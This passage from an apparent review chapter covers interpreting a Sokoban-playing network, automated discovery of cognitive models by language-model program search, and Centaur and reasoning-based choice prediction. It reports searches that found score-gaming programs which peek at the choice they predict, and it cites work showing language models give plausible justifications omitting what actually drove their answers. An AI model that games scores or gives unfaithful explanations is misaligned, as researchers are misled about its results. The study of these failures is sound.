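
Once they knew what the channels represented, they could interpret the weights between them. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker weights allow a path to turn.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it.
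4. Where two directions compete on the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

Another network, trained with reward on a decision task, developed similar competition. According to *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025), the network's units formed groups with strong excitation within each group and inhibition between groups, although nobody had specified this structure.

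In one of several tests of their account of the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the path channels from carrying information between moves, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Disrupting 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

To test the role of walls, they changed negative activity to positive where it seemed to be erasing a path. If their account is right, the path should then survive. It did in 85.1% of cases for the channels that represent later moves, but in only 48.9% for those that represent the next few moves. They suggest that negative activity in this second group also serves other purposes, such as competition between directions.

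Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action at 10,000 points in ordinary levels. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe, and the margins of error overlap. For the channels that represent the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation. This conclusion is too strong for the box probes, which did change behaviour in both studies. The results better support their narrower point that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

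These percentages don't measure how much of the agent's behaviour the account explains. Twenty-one of the channels have no label. The researchers can't yet explain when the agent stops pushing one box and turns to another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan. When they predicted the activity of the box channels from the board and the agent's future moves, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was about 0.66, which corresponds to 44% of the variance. They consider this a lower bound because their regression was very simple.

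An automatic labelling method found the same main features (path channels and the weights that extend them) in four more networks trained from different starting points. All five networks share a design that gives each square of the board its own set of numbers, which makes a plan easy to locate. A network without this design might store the same plan in a form that is much harder to find, or learn a different algorithm.

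### What fitting, decoding and editing each support

The agent's preference for short routes shows how a good description of behaviour can be wrong about the mechanism. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step during training, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes. A psychologist might fit a model that compares route lengths and estimate the penalty the agent assigns to each step. The model would probably predict the agent's choices well.

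Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly completed routes already in its activity, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The agent took the longer route when both were two squares short of completion, but took the shorter one when the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two. The network apparently tends to adopt whichever route connects first, rather than comparing their lengths. Since routes grow at a limited speed, the shorter one normally connects first.

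| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A cognitive model fits the network's choices | The model predicts choices in similar conditions | Whether the network computes the model's variables |
| A probe decodes a variable from the activity | The activity contains information about the variable | Whether the network uses it |
| Editing the activity changes behaviour as predicted | That activity can influence the behaviour | Whether the network normally relies on it, and what else contributes |

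An edit is most informative when its predicted effect is specific. Almost any large disturbance will make an agent play worse, but few would make it take the longer route and still solve the level. The same standard applies to the edits Kim and colleagues made to their networks and to the removal of designed modules. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to repair a failure. The original network could not solve certain zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because its plans faded before they were complete. After the weights that maintain and extend plans were multiplied by 1.2, it could solve these levels at sizes up to 25 by 25.

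### Why human-like behaviour doesn't show a shared mechanism

A person who plays Sokoban may also choose short routes, see dead ends in advance and do better with more time. They could do this by comparing lengths, by imagining one push after another, or by growing routes from both ends as the network does. These methods usually lead to the same route, so researchers can tell them apart only where their predictions differ.

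The network extends routes for several boxes at once, so adding a box that doesn't get in the way of the others should barely increase the number of updates it needs. Someone who plans one box at a time should take longer with each additional box. If people's planning time rose and the network's did not, the two would use different mechanisms even if they made the same moves. If neither rose, people might still use a different method that also plans several boxes at once, so researchers would need more specific evidence, such as the order in which parts of a route appear in brain activity.

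## Symbolic models found by automated search

Taufeeque and colleagues had to work backwards from a network's weights to learn how it plans in Sokoban. An automated search can instead produce a model that is already a formula or a short program. Zhu and colleagues describe cognitive models of this kind as "inherently interpretable" because they are code. But while the variable names in a handwritten model record what the researcher meant each quantity to represent, a language model generates the names and comments along with the code, and the search keeps the program because it predicts choices well. Readers have to check whether the code does what its names suggest.

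### From a fitted network to a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that computes a given set of outputs from their inputs. In cognitive modelling, the outputs can come from a network that researchers have already fitted to behaviour. They feed the network many inputs and record its outputs. Software then combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and exponentiation until it finds a short formula that matches the recorded outputs.

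Suppose a network outputs 1.00, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22 for inputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best straight line misses by up to 0.07, while exp(−0.5x) matches every output to two decimals with a single constant. But 1 − 0.45x + 0.063x² also comes within 0.02 of every output. At x = 6, outside the tested range, the exponential gives 0.05 and the quadratic gives 0.57. A formula that predicts behaviour in new conditions is therefore better supported than one that only matches the network.

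*Learning Efficiently in Uncertain and Structured Worlds* (D'Ambrogio, 2026) studied how people decide whether to gather more information about two options before choosing one. Handcrafted equations covered the parts of the process that existing theory describes, and a network learned how much people value further information. Symbolic regression then turned the network into exponential functions that combine evidence about the option a person is looking at with evidence about the other one. The resulting equations also predicted behaviour in separate tasks where people trade off exploring against choosing options they already know.

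Other groups apply equation discovery to learning itself. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* presents SPICE, which fits recurrent networks to behaviour and then derives equations with few terms from those networks. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) report a nonlinear learning rule, whereas Eckstein and colleagues found an almost linear one when they let a network replace the delta rule. A formula can use only the inputs that researchers supply, so such results can differ because of those inputs as well as the people studied.

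### How the search loop works

Researchers have also searched for whole programs, originally by changing code at random. *Evolving Understandable Cognitive Models* used genetic programming, which mutates and recombines programs and keeps those that score well, to model errors and reaction times in a memory task. The search produced so many candidates that the researchers needed other techniques to narrow them to a small, varied set that a person could study.

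FunSearch, which *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* introduced, has a language model propose the changes. It suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. The checking matters because language models often produce confident nonsense. Adapted to cognitive models, the loop works like this:

1. The researcher supplies a starting program and a description of the task.
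2. The language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes new versions.
3. An ordinary optimization algorithm fits each new program's parameters to each participant.
4. The software scores the fitted program, usually on choices that it did not use for fitting.
5. The best programs go into the next request to the language model.

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) points out that the original FunSearch had no parameters to fit. Cognitive models need them because people who use the same rule may learn at different rates. The language model therefore searches for the structure of the rule, and an optimizer fits each person's learning rate.

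Suppose the score is the BIC, which adds about 3.8 points per parameter for 45 choices. A delta-rule program with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −31, so its BIC is 69.6. The language model adds a tendency to repeat choices, which raises the log-likelihood to −28.5 and lowers the BIC to 68.4 despite the extra parameter. Another version has separate learning rates for wins and losses, with a log-likelihood of −30.2 and a BIC of 71.8. The program with repetition is now the most likely starting point for the next round. The software usually maintains several separate populations of programs, called islands, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

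### CogFunSearch and GeCCo

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used this loop in a system called CogFunSearch. They report that, on reward-learning data from three species, the programs it discovered outperformed the best existing cognitive models for each species.

According to a summary on the website Deep Paper, the data came from 862 people choosing among four options, 20 rats choosing between two, and 347 fruit flies choosing between odours in a Y-shaped maze. The researchers fitted each subject's parameters on half of its sessions and scored the program on the other half, then swapped the halves. For the rats, the best program predicted every test animal better than the handcrafted model did. The programs closed most of the gap between the handcrafted models and recurrent networks, which still predicted somewhat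 better.

According to the same summary, the best program for people makes learned values drift towards their average. If the four options average 50 points, an option last valued at 20 rises to 29 with a drift rate of 0.3. Under the more common assumption that values decay to zero, it would fall to 14. With the new rule, a person would gradually come to see a neglected bad option as ordinary and find it more attractive to try again. The program also counts the trials since the person last switched. The best program for rats has the same habit and gambler's-fallacy components as the handcrafted model, but each update to the chosen option also changes the value of the other option.

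The more complex programs tended to fit better. In *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal* (2025), a social-media thread about the work, the team says it selected its final programs mostly for accuracy, and that other researchers could choose simpler ones that fit somewhat worse. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, optimizes programs for simplicity as well as fit during the search. The researchers still misread one of the resulting programs at first, as an earlier section described.

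GeCCo, introduced by Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, also has a language model propose cognitive models and revise them based on how well they fit. The researchers tested it with three openly available language models on decision making, learning, planning and working memory. They report that the cognitive models it produced matched or surpassed the best ones from the literature.

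### Programs that use the answer

A search that rewards only a good score can find programs that use the choices they are supposed to predict. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes one such program, found by the paper's own system, DisCo. The program adds a number to the value of the option that the participant is about to choose, then calculates the choice probabilities. If two options are both worth 0.5, the added number is 1 and the inverse temperature is 3, the program gives the chosen option a probability of 0.95. A comment in the code labels this line an "optimism bias", which sounds like a psychological mechanism.

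DisCo therefore includes a Validator, which rejects programs before fitting if they fail any of four checks:

- A program must give the same predictions every time it runs on the same data.
- It must not use the current choice to predict that choice.
- Its predictions must not change when the software scrambles later trials.
- It must not count backwards from the start of the data. In Python, asking for the trial before the first one returns the last one, which leaks information from the end of the session.

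A program that models exploration by drawing a random number on each trial gets a different score each time it runs, so the search can keep it because of a lucky draw. The win-stay-lose-shift model described earlier avoids this problem by including the chance of a random choice in its probabilities.

Another component, the Cleaner, looks for redundant parameters. It flags two parameters if their estimates are very highly correlated across participants, and a single parameter if its estimate barely varies across participants. The language model then removes or merges the flagged parameters, and the simpler program replaces the original if its BIC is comparable. This catches some parameters that have similar effects, but a low correlation doesn't show that the data identify either one. Parameter recovery would test identifiability more directly.

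Kwon and colleagues ran DisCo on the two-step task with and without the two components. They started the search from either a model-free learner or a hybrid that also plans. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the BIC over five runs.

| Components in use | Search from the model-free learner | Search from the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Validator and Cleaner | 221.16 ± 1.75 | 221.32 ± 2.83 |
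| Validator only | 218.07 ± 3.22 | 222.34 ± 4.13 |
| Cleaner only | 199.41 ± 38.05 | 195.09 ± 33.26 |
| Neither | 158.35 ± 65.54 | 224.52 ± 3.51 |

Searches without the Validator produced the lowest average scores, which would normally indicate better models, but up to 17.8% of the programs they accepted used random draws and up to 2.5% used the current choice. One run reached a BIC of 36.76, which requires assigning an average probability of at least 0.91 to the choices people made. Programs that passed the checks averaged about 0.6.

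The evidence for the Cleaner is weaker. Kwon and colleagues say it makes the search more stable, and when the Validator was on, scores did vary slightly less with the Cleaner than without it. When the Validator was off, however, scores still differed greatly between runs even with the Cleaner.

### Three tasks and their baselines

Kwon and colleagues tested the full system on planning, learning and memory. The planning data came from the two-step task. In the learning task, one of three options gave a reward 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials. In the memory task, people judged whether they had seen words before. Each run generated 200 programs, and the researchers evaluated the selected program on a held-out fifth of the participants. For each participant, they fitted parameters to the first half of the trials and calculated the BIC on the second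 half.

| Task | Participants | Baseline model | Baseline BIC | DisCo, starting from the baseline | DisCo, starting from a minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 548 | Model-free learning plus planning | 255.22 | 221.32 | 240.54 |
| Learning | 386 | Separate learning rates for positive and negative errors | 76.06 | 74.49 | 70.64 |
| Memory | 1,358 | Signal detection | 61.81 | 56.03 | 51.95 |

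DisCo's average score beat the baseline's in every task. However, the planning baseline was easy to beat because it is a simplified version of the model by Daw and colleagues. For instance, it omits the tendency to repeat choices, a feature that improves many learning models.

The winning program from the hybrid keeps the planning weight w, lets all values decay, and changes the value of the last first-stage choice after a loss. Suppose A is worth 0.50, B is worth 0.45, and the inverse temperature is 3. The probability of choosing A is then 0.54. If the person has just chosen A without reward and the program subtracts 0.1, A counts as 0.40 and the probability falls to 0.46. The loss therefore affects the next choice directly as well as through learning, much as in win-stay-lose-shift. A psychologist can understand and test this proposal without knowing how the search arrived at it.

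The improvement in the learning task comes less from new psychology than from a smaller penalty for parameters. Starting from the minimal model, the search found the ordinary delta rule with one learning rate, which is a special case of the baseline. DisCo still penalizes each parameter when it calculates the BIC, although a held-out score already shows when parameters don't help. With 45 scored choices, removing one parameter lowers the BIC by about 3.8 points, which accounts for most of the 5.4-point advantage over the baseline.

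When the search starts from the baseline, the best program uses one learning rate and lets the values of unchosen options decay. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people differ in how quickly they forget, rather than in how they respond to good and bad outcomes. But the best run from the baseline scored 70.27 and the best run from the minimal model scored 70.57, which hardly distinguishes forgetting from a plain delta rule.

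### What the names in the code refer to

The memory programs show how little a better score may have to do with a better theory. The signal-detection baseline assumes that old words feel more familiar than new ones on average, and that people say yes when familiarity exceeds a criterion c:

P(yes to an old word) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(yes to a new word) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here d′ measures how well the person tells old from new, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person with d′ = 2 and c = 0 says yes to 84% of old words and 16% of new ones.

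The program that DisCo found from the minimal model also has two parameters, one for the general tendency to say yes and one for the difference between old and new words. With values of −1.67 and 3.33, it gives the same 84% and 16%. The program's 10-point advantage probably comes from limits on the parameters, which make predictions less extreme for people who made no mistakes in the first half. It can't come from a better account of memory, since either model can produce almost any pair of percentages.

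The program stores the difference between old and new words as "bias". Psychologists normally use that term for a general tendency to say yes, which the program stores as "response_bias". A comment in the code gives the correct definition, but a researcher who relied on the name would misinterpret a correlation between "bias" and symptoms of depression.

The best memory program found by starting from the signal-detection baseline passes c through an S-shaped function, so the effective criterion always lies between 0 and 1. A person who says yes to 90% of old words and 40% of new ones needs a criterion of about −0.51, which this program cannot represent. It has the same number of parameters as the baseline but describes fewer people. When Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored the models on all trials, the DisCo programs that started from this baseline had an average BIC of 89.92, worse than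 signal detection's 83.51.

Starting from the minimal model, DisCo found a planning program that uses one variable, Q2, in two ways. Q2 stores two numbers. When the program updates the first-stage choice, it treats them as the values of the two screens. When it predicts the second choice, it treats them as the values of the two options, regardless of which screen the person is on. A reward for choosing the first option on the second screen therefore also raises the value of the first screen. This is easier to see in code than it would be in a network, but only for someone who traces every use of Q2. The Validator checks what information a program uses, but not whether each variable keeps one meaning. All the runs that started from the minimal model still scored better than the hybrid baseline.

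Kwon and colleagues also compared the fitted parameters with measurements from outside the task. In the programs that started from the hybrid, w was higher in younger people and in people with higher IQ scores, in line with earlier research. This supports calling w a "planning weight", but w was already part of the starting model. Without the Validator, w showed the same pattern in four of five runs, so this pattern doesn't guarantee that a program is valid.

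### GeCCo and DisCo on the same data

In a direct comparison, all five DisCo runs on each task ended with a valid program, while only three of five GeCCo runs did. GeCCo lets the language model write the code that calculates the likelihood, which allows further mistakes, such as choice probabilities that don't add up to one. DisCo uses fixed code for this calculation.

The ranking of the valid programs depended on how Kwon and colleagues scored them. With parameters fitted to the first half and tested on the second, DisCo did better on every task. On the memory task GeCCo's average BIC was 838, whereas guessing would score about 69. Its programs adjusted the criterion according to earlier responses, which matched the first half closely and made confident mistakes in the second. When the researchers fitted and scored the programs on all trials, GeCCo had the best memory score, and the two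 systems were almost equal on the other tasks:

| Task | DisCo | GeCCo |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 384.91 | 384.57 |
| Learning | 125.02 | 125.41 |
| Memory | 89.92 | 76.87 |

The planning programs behind these nearly equal scores offer different explanations. DisCo's program has a planning weight and a direct reaction to losses, while GeCCo's has neither. In the learning task, both systems found programs with forgetting, but it applies only to the unchosen options in DisCo's program and to all options in GeCCo's. A researcher who had run only one system would have had a readable program but no sign of the alternative.

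### Programs for individual mistakes

Automated search can also produce a separate program for each response. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) did this for puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Solvers infer the rule instead of learning from repeated rewards, but the study tests the same idea, that a readable program can explain behaviour.

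Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis starts from a program that solves the puzzle. It gives a language model this program and a person's wrong answer, and prompts it for changes to a few lines that would produce that answer. The software runs each changed program and keeps it if its output matches the person's answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. After removing probable slips, blank grids and copies of the examples, the researchers requested 15 sets of changes for each distinct error that remained.

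The method reproduced 49.1% of the remaining 7,402 wrong attempts. Testing all of the more than 16 million possible single-line changes reproduced about half as many as the method did on the same puzzles. The programs for people's errors were also simpler than the correct ones. On puzzles with handwritten solutions, they were 19.1% shorter on average, compared with 5.2% for programs that the same procedure produced from correct answers.

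About 21% of the reproduced errors matched programs that work for some of a puzzle's examples but not all. In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the least common shape red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people often settle for a rule that explains enough of what they see. They also note that puzzle designers may put simple examples first, so a rule that ignores a later exception would still fit the early examples.

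A match is weaker evidence here than in a learning model, because the language model is given the answer it must reproduce. Showing that a program captures the person's rule would require predicting, for example, what the same person would do with another grid. A program represents a rule the person may have applied, but LeGris and colleagues state that it does not describe how the person inferred that rule. Response times or spoken thoughts could provide evidence about the inference.

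### The same programs for reasoning models

LeGris and colleagues also applied the method to errors by reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, along with Qwen3.5-27B. In the table, "extra shortening" is how many percentage points shorter the programs for errors were than those for correct answers, on puzzles that people and all the models sometimes got wrong.

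| Model | Accuracy | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 |

People solved an estimated 59.9% on a single attempt. The comparison among the three GPT-OSS settings is the most informative because only the effort differs. With more effort, the model's errors corresponded to less simplified rules, consistent with the idea that limited resources lead to simple rules.

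People and models made broadly similar kinds of errors, most often by relying on the wrong feature, but they tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. Their programs also differed in detail, with added arithmetic in about 5% of human errors and 10–16% of each model's, while people more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step. Classifiers that used such details could tell people from the weaker models but not reliably from the stronger ones.

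### Several programs for one behaviour

The method found a median of two different programs for each ARC error it could reproduce. To check how often it finds the right one, LeGris and colleagues created 148 errors by changing correct programs in known ways. When they allowed three changed lines, the method found a matching program for all but one error, but it recovered the exact program that had produced the error only about two thirds of the time.

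In one example, every isolated cell should become a 3 × 3 square of a new colour, but the centre keeps its old colour. A program could produce this error by recolouring only the background around the cell or by omitting the step that fills in the square. Both programs produce the same grid, but the researchers classify the first error as a rule applied too narrowly and the second as a missing step. When the method found a different program from the original, the classifier assigned the original category only 57% of the time.

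This is the identifiability problem again, with whole programs in place of parameter values. Automated search makes the problem easier to see because it can produce many competing programs, and researchers can then look for a condition in which their predictions differ. DisCo's forgetting program predicts that people will be slower to return to an option the longer they have gone without choosing it. With a decay rate of 0.2, an option worth 0.5 falls to 0.16 after five trials without a choice and to 0.05 after ten. In the baseline, it stays at 0.5. An experiment could test this by varying how long the new best option has gone unchosen before the swap.

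Choosing the shortest program doesn't fully solve the problem, because a program's length depends on the programming language. LeGris and colleagues used a language with 160 built-in operations, which its developer designed to solve ARC puzzles. The language has one command for rotating a grid by 180 degrees and another for mirroring it. Without the rotation command, the rotation would take two mirror operations, and a person who rotated the grid would seem to have used a more complicated rule than someone who mirrored it. The researchers also start from a solution that is only one of many ways to write the correct rule. They replicated their main findings on puzzles where a language model had written the solutions, so one programmer's style is unlikely to explain them.

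The BIC penalizes a program for parameters that vary between people, but not for additional lines of code or for constants that the language model writes into it. A search can therefore lower the BIC by fixing a parameter at the same value for everyone, even if the resulting program is just as hard to follow.

### Familiar theories

The language model that proposes programs was probably trained on much of the literature on learning. In DisCo's learning task, the search began with a model that chose at random and arrived at the delta rule and softmax, including a learning rate named "alpha". This result is weak independent support for the delta rule, because a language model is likely to propose it early. The instructions also specified that the model must learn option values from experience. Removing the general task description from the planning instructions barely changed the scores, but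 the starting program and variable names such as "reward" still pointed to a familiar kind of model.

The starting model mattered more than the wording of the instructions. Starting from an established model helped the search in the planning task, but in the other two tasks the search found better-scoring programs without one. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that prior theory can help or hinder the search. For ARC, LeGris and colleagues warn that language models from the same family both proposed and classified the programs, so the models' tendencies may have shaped the error categories.

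Researchers could measure this bias by running the search on simulated learners. One learner might use the delta rule and another an equally short rule that is absent from the literature, such as updating values only after two identical outcomes in a row. If the search recovered the delta rule but replaced the unfamiliar rule with a mixture of forgetting and repetition, its failure to find new mechanisms in people would be weak evidence that none exist.

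## Language models that explain human choices in words

Language models can also predict people's choices directly, without writing a program. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known such model, Centaur, which was trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted choices better than specialised cognitive models in almost every comparison. However, its predictions come from a network with 70 billion unlabelled parameters, and critics deny that these predictions explain anything. Other researchers have trained a language model to write out its reasons before it predicts a choice, so that psychologists can read those reasons as a theory of the choice.

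### How Centaur predicts choices

Binz and colleagues turned each participant's session into a text containing the instructions and the full history of trials. The collection, called Psych-101, covers about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, by training it further on these texts. They scored only its predictions of what participants did. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and adjusted only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

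The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better. Only the first row covers experiments included in Centaur's training.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
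| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur gave people's actual responses a typical probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. As with the recurrent networks of Eckstein and colleagues, part of this gap may come from differences between people, since each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everyone. In the three-option bandit, the cognitive model used parameters from a two-option task and scored close to the 1.10 that random guessing would score. The table therefore shows that Centaur transfers well to new tasks, but not how far it would beat a cognitive model fitted to each person.

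The researchers also had Centaur play a two-armed bandit, feeding its own choices back to it as input. It scored 54.1 on average, close to people's 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did.

### Whether prediction amounts to explanation

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) praise the dataset but argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind, because such a theory has to propose mechanisms. A theory also rules out some patterns of behavior, and they say no serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall over time, or better recall of long lists than of short ones. Centaur could learn either pattern if the training data contained it, so its success with human data doesn't explain why people show the opposite.

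Orr and colleagues also give the reinforcement of unrewarded actions as an example of what theories exclude. Collins's habit component comes close to this, since it strengthens whichever key a person presses, right or wrong. They may therefore be too confident about what theories exclude, but the case also supports their argument. Collins's finding was informative because models based on reward learning had predicted something else.

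Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on predicting how others play economic games. It was right about human players 64% of the time and about artificial players 35% of the time, and people had also been better at predicting humans. This suggests that the trained model is specific to human behaviour, but Orr and colleagues' objection is to the training method, which could have fitted the same network to the artificial players instead.

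Orr and colleagues also ask what researchers would learn if Centaur predicted badly. The fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's architecture or any of its parameters, and none of these is a claim about the mind. Their title therefore borrows "not even wrong", the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for ideas too vague to be tested.

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Binz and colleagues did not test the model severely and that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. In posts about these tests, Bowers (2025) reports that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, whereas people usually manage about seven, and that it could respond accurately in 1 millisecond when asked to. Orr and colleagues point out that a response time from Centaur is just more predicted text. Binz and colleagues predicted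 human response times well by calculating them from how uncertain Centaur's predictions were, without asking it for a time. The 1-millisecond test therefore doesn't undermine their result, but the result doesn't address Centaur's lack of a human-like memory limit.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and either removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to output J. Centaur did best with the original text, but it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two tasks when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

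The result from the choices alone is the strongest evidence for this, because a model that sees no stimuli or rewards can't be using them. It can use people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices, which is real human behaviour but isn't very informative about how they solve the task. The other two conditions provide weaker evidence. In one of the tasks, people accept or reject trees for a garden, and the text reports after each choice how many points they earned or missed, so a reader could infer most of the task from that. And if the recorded participant keeps accepting trees despite an instruction to press the key for rejecting them, a good predictor should disregard the instruction.

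*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) traces the dispute to the assumption, which Centaur's proponents do not defend, that similar behaviour is enough to infer similar cognition. The problem of distinguishing possible mechanisms from actual ones arises here again, on a much larger scale.

### Using Centaur to improve a readable model

Binz and colleagues say the next step is to translate Centaur into a finished theory, and they give an example of how the model could help. In the example experiment, people saw whether each of four experts had rated two products positively or negatively, then picked a product. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. One explanation was that a participant picks the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follows the most reliable expert. They wrote this rule as a formal model, which had an AIC of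 181.7, far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

They then inspected the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, a method called scientific regret minimization. Each time, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was favoured by a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert. This lowered the AIC to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automates the procedure by having a language model make the revisions.

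This is a limited but reasonable reply to the critics. The short model is the explanation, and Centaur was used to find choices that were predictable but still unexplained.

Even the short model's meaning is open to dispute. Counting gives every positive rating a weight of 1, while following the best expert gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the model averages these weights equally, it gives the experts weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. The original study had already considered a strategy that adds up ratings with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two heuristics and do not add up weighted ratings. But if the averaging works as described, both models do the same calculation with different weights, and the choices can't show which description is true of the person.

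### Rewarding forecasts that come with reasons

Zhu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Centaur, accept that predictive models of this kind explain little. They wanted a model that both predicts people's choices and explains them in ordinary language. Their data cover 14,564 problems in which people chose between two gambles. In one, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B has a 90% chance of paying $25 and a 10% chance of paying $92. Option B is worth $31.70 on average, but some people prefer the certain $27.

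The researchers started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller language model than Centaur, and trained it as follows:

1. The model reads a problem and writes 12 answers. Each contains a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before it gives its answer, and then a forecast of the share of people who chose each option.
2. Each answer earns one minus the error in its forecast, plus a small bonus for the right format. An impossible forecast, such as shares that don't add up to 100%, earns nothing for accuracy.
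3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 12 answers from each answer's reward.
4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely, including their reasoning, and the others less likely.

Suppose 71% of people chose option B and three answers give forecasts of 75%, 60% and 40%. Their rewards are 0.96, 0.89 and 0.69, which average about 0.85, so their adjustments are +0.11, +0.04 and −0.16. False reasoning gets the same reward as true reasoning if both lead to the same forecast.

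The standard version of this algorithm also divides each adjustment by the spread of rewards in the group, which makes trivial differences count as much as large ones. If two answers earn 0.90 and 0.91, for example, the division increases their adjustments from ±0.005 to ±1. Trained this way, the model calculated the average payoff of both gambles in every problem and then always forecast 50%, the most common share in the data. Removing the division helped, but other reward formulas and bonuses for varied forecasts didn't.

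On 1,462 new problems, the trained model had a mean squared error of .0148, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on the correct shares without any reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an error of .0144 and Centaur's method gave .0155, and the differences were not statistically significant. Reasoning did not measurably reduce accuracy, but it took 80 hours on four processors, compared with about five hours on one. The best earlier neural network for these data, which combines several theories of choice, had an error of .0113, so the language models still missed some of what is predictable.

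### Whether the text affects the forecast

A written explanation can influence the model's forecast, accurately describe the people whose choices it explains, and convince readers. It can do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

To test how the reasoning influences the forecast, Zhu and colleagues removed the final forecast from each answer and had another model finish the answer from the remaining reasoning. The table lists the resulting errors.

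| Source of the reasoning | Untrained model makes the forecast | Trained model makes the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | .0694 | .0695 |
| Model trained with reinforcement learning | .0212 | .0148 |
| Model fine-tuned on the shares | .0785 | – |
| Model fine-tuned with Centaur's method | .0728 | – |

Giving the untrained model the trained model's reasoning removed 88% of the error gap between them. When the trained model was given the untrained model's reasoning, it did no better than the untrained model. Most of what the trained model had learned about people's choices therefore affected its forecasts through the written reasoning.

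The last two rows show that a model can predict choices accurately and still give useless reasons. The fine-tuned models were as accurate as the one trained with reinforcement learning when they answered directly. But when the researchers asked them to reason first, the reasoning they wrote didn't help the untrained model at all. Evidently, their reasoning didn't express what they had stored in their weights during training.

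One weakness of the swap is that the researchers removed only the formatted forecast at the end. Their analysis lists "producing a final prediction" among the common kinds of reasoning step, so the remaining text may still have included the conclusion that most people would prefer option B, which the other model could have copied. A more specific test would change one step, for instance from "people avoid risk" to "people seek risk", and check whether the forecast moved in the matching direction.

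A text that influences the forecast may still be unfaithful, because it may omit something else that influenced the forecast. Researchers can measure such omissions by introducing an influence themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their plausible justifications hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

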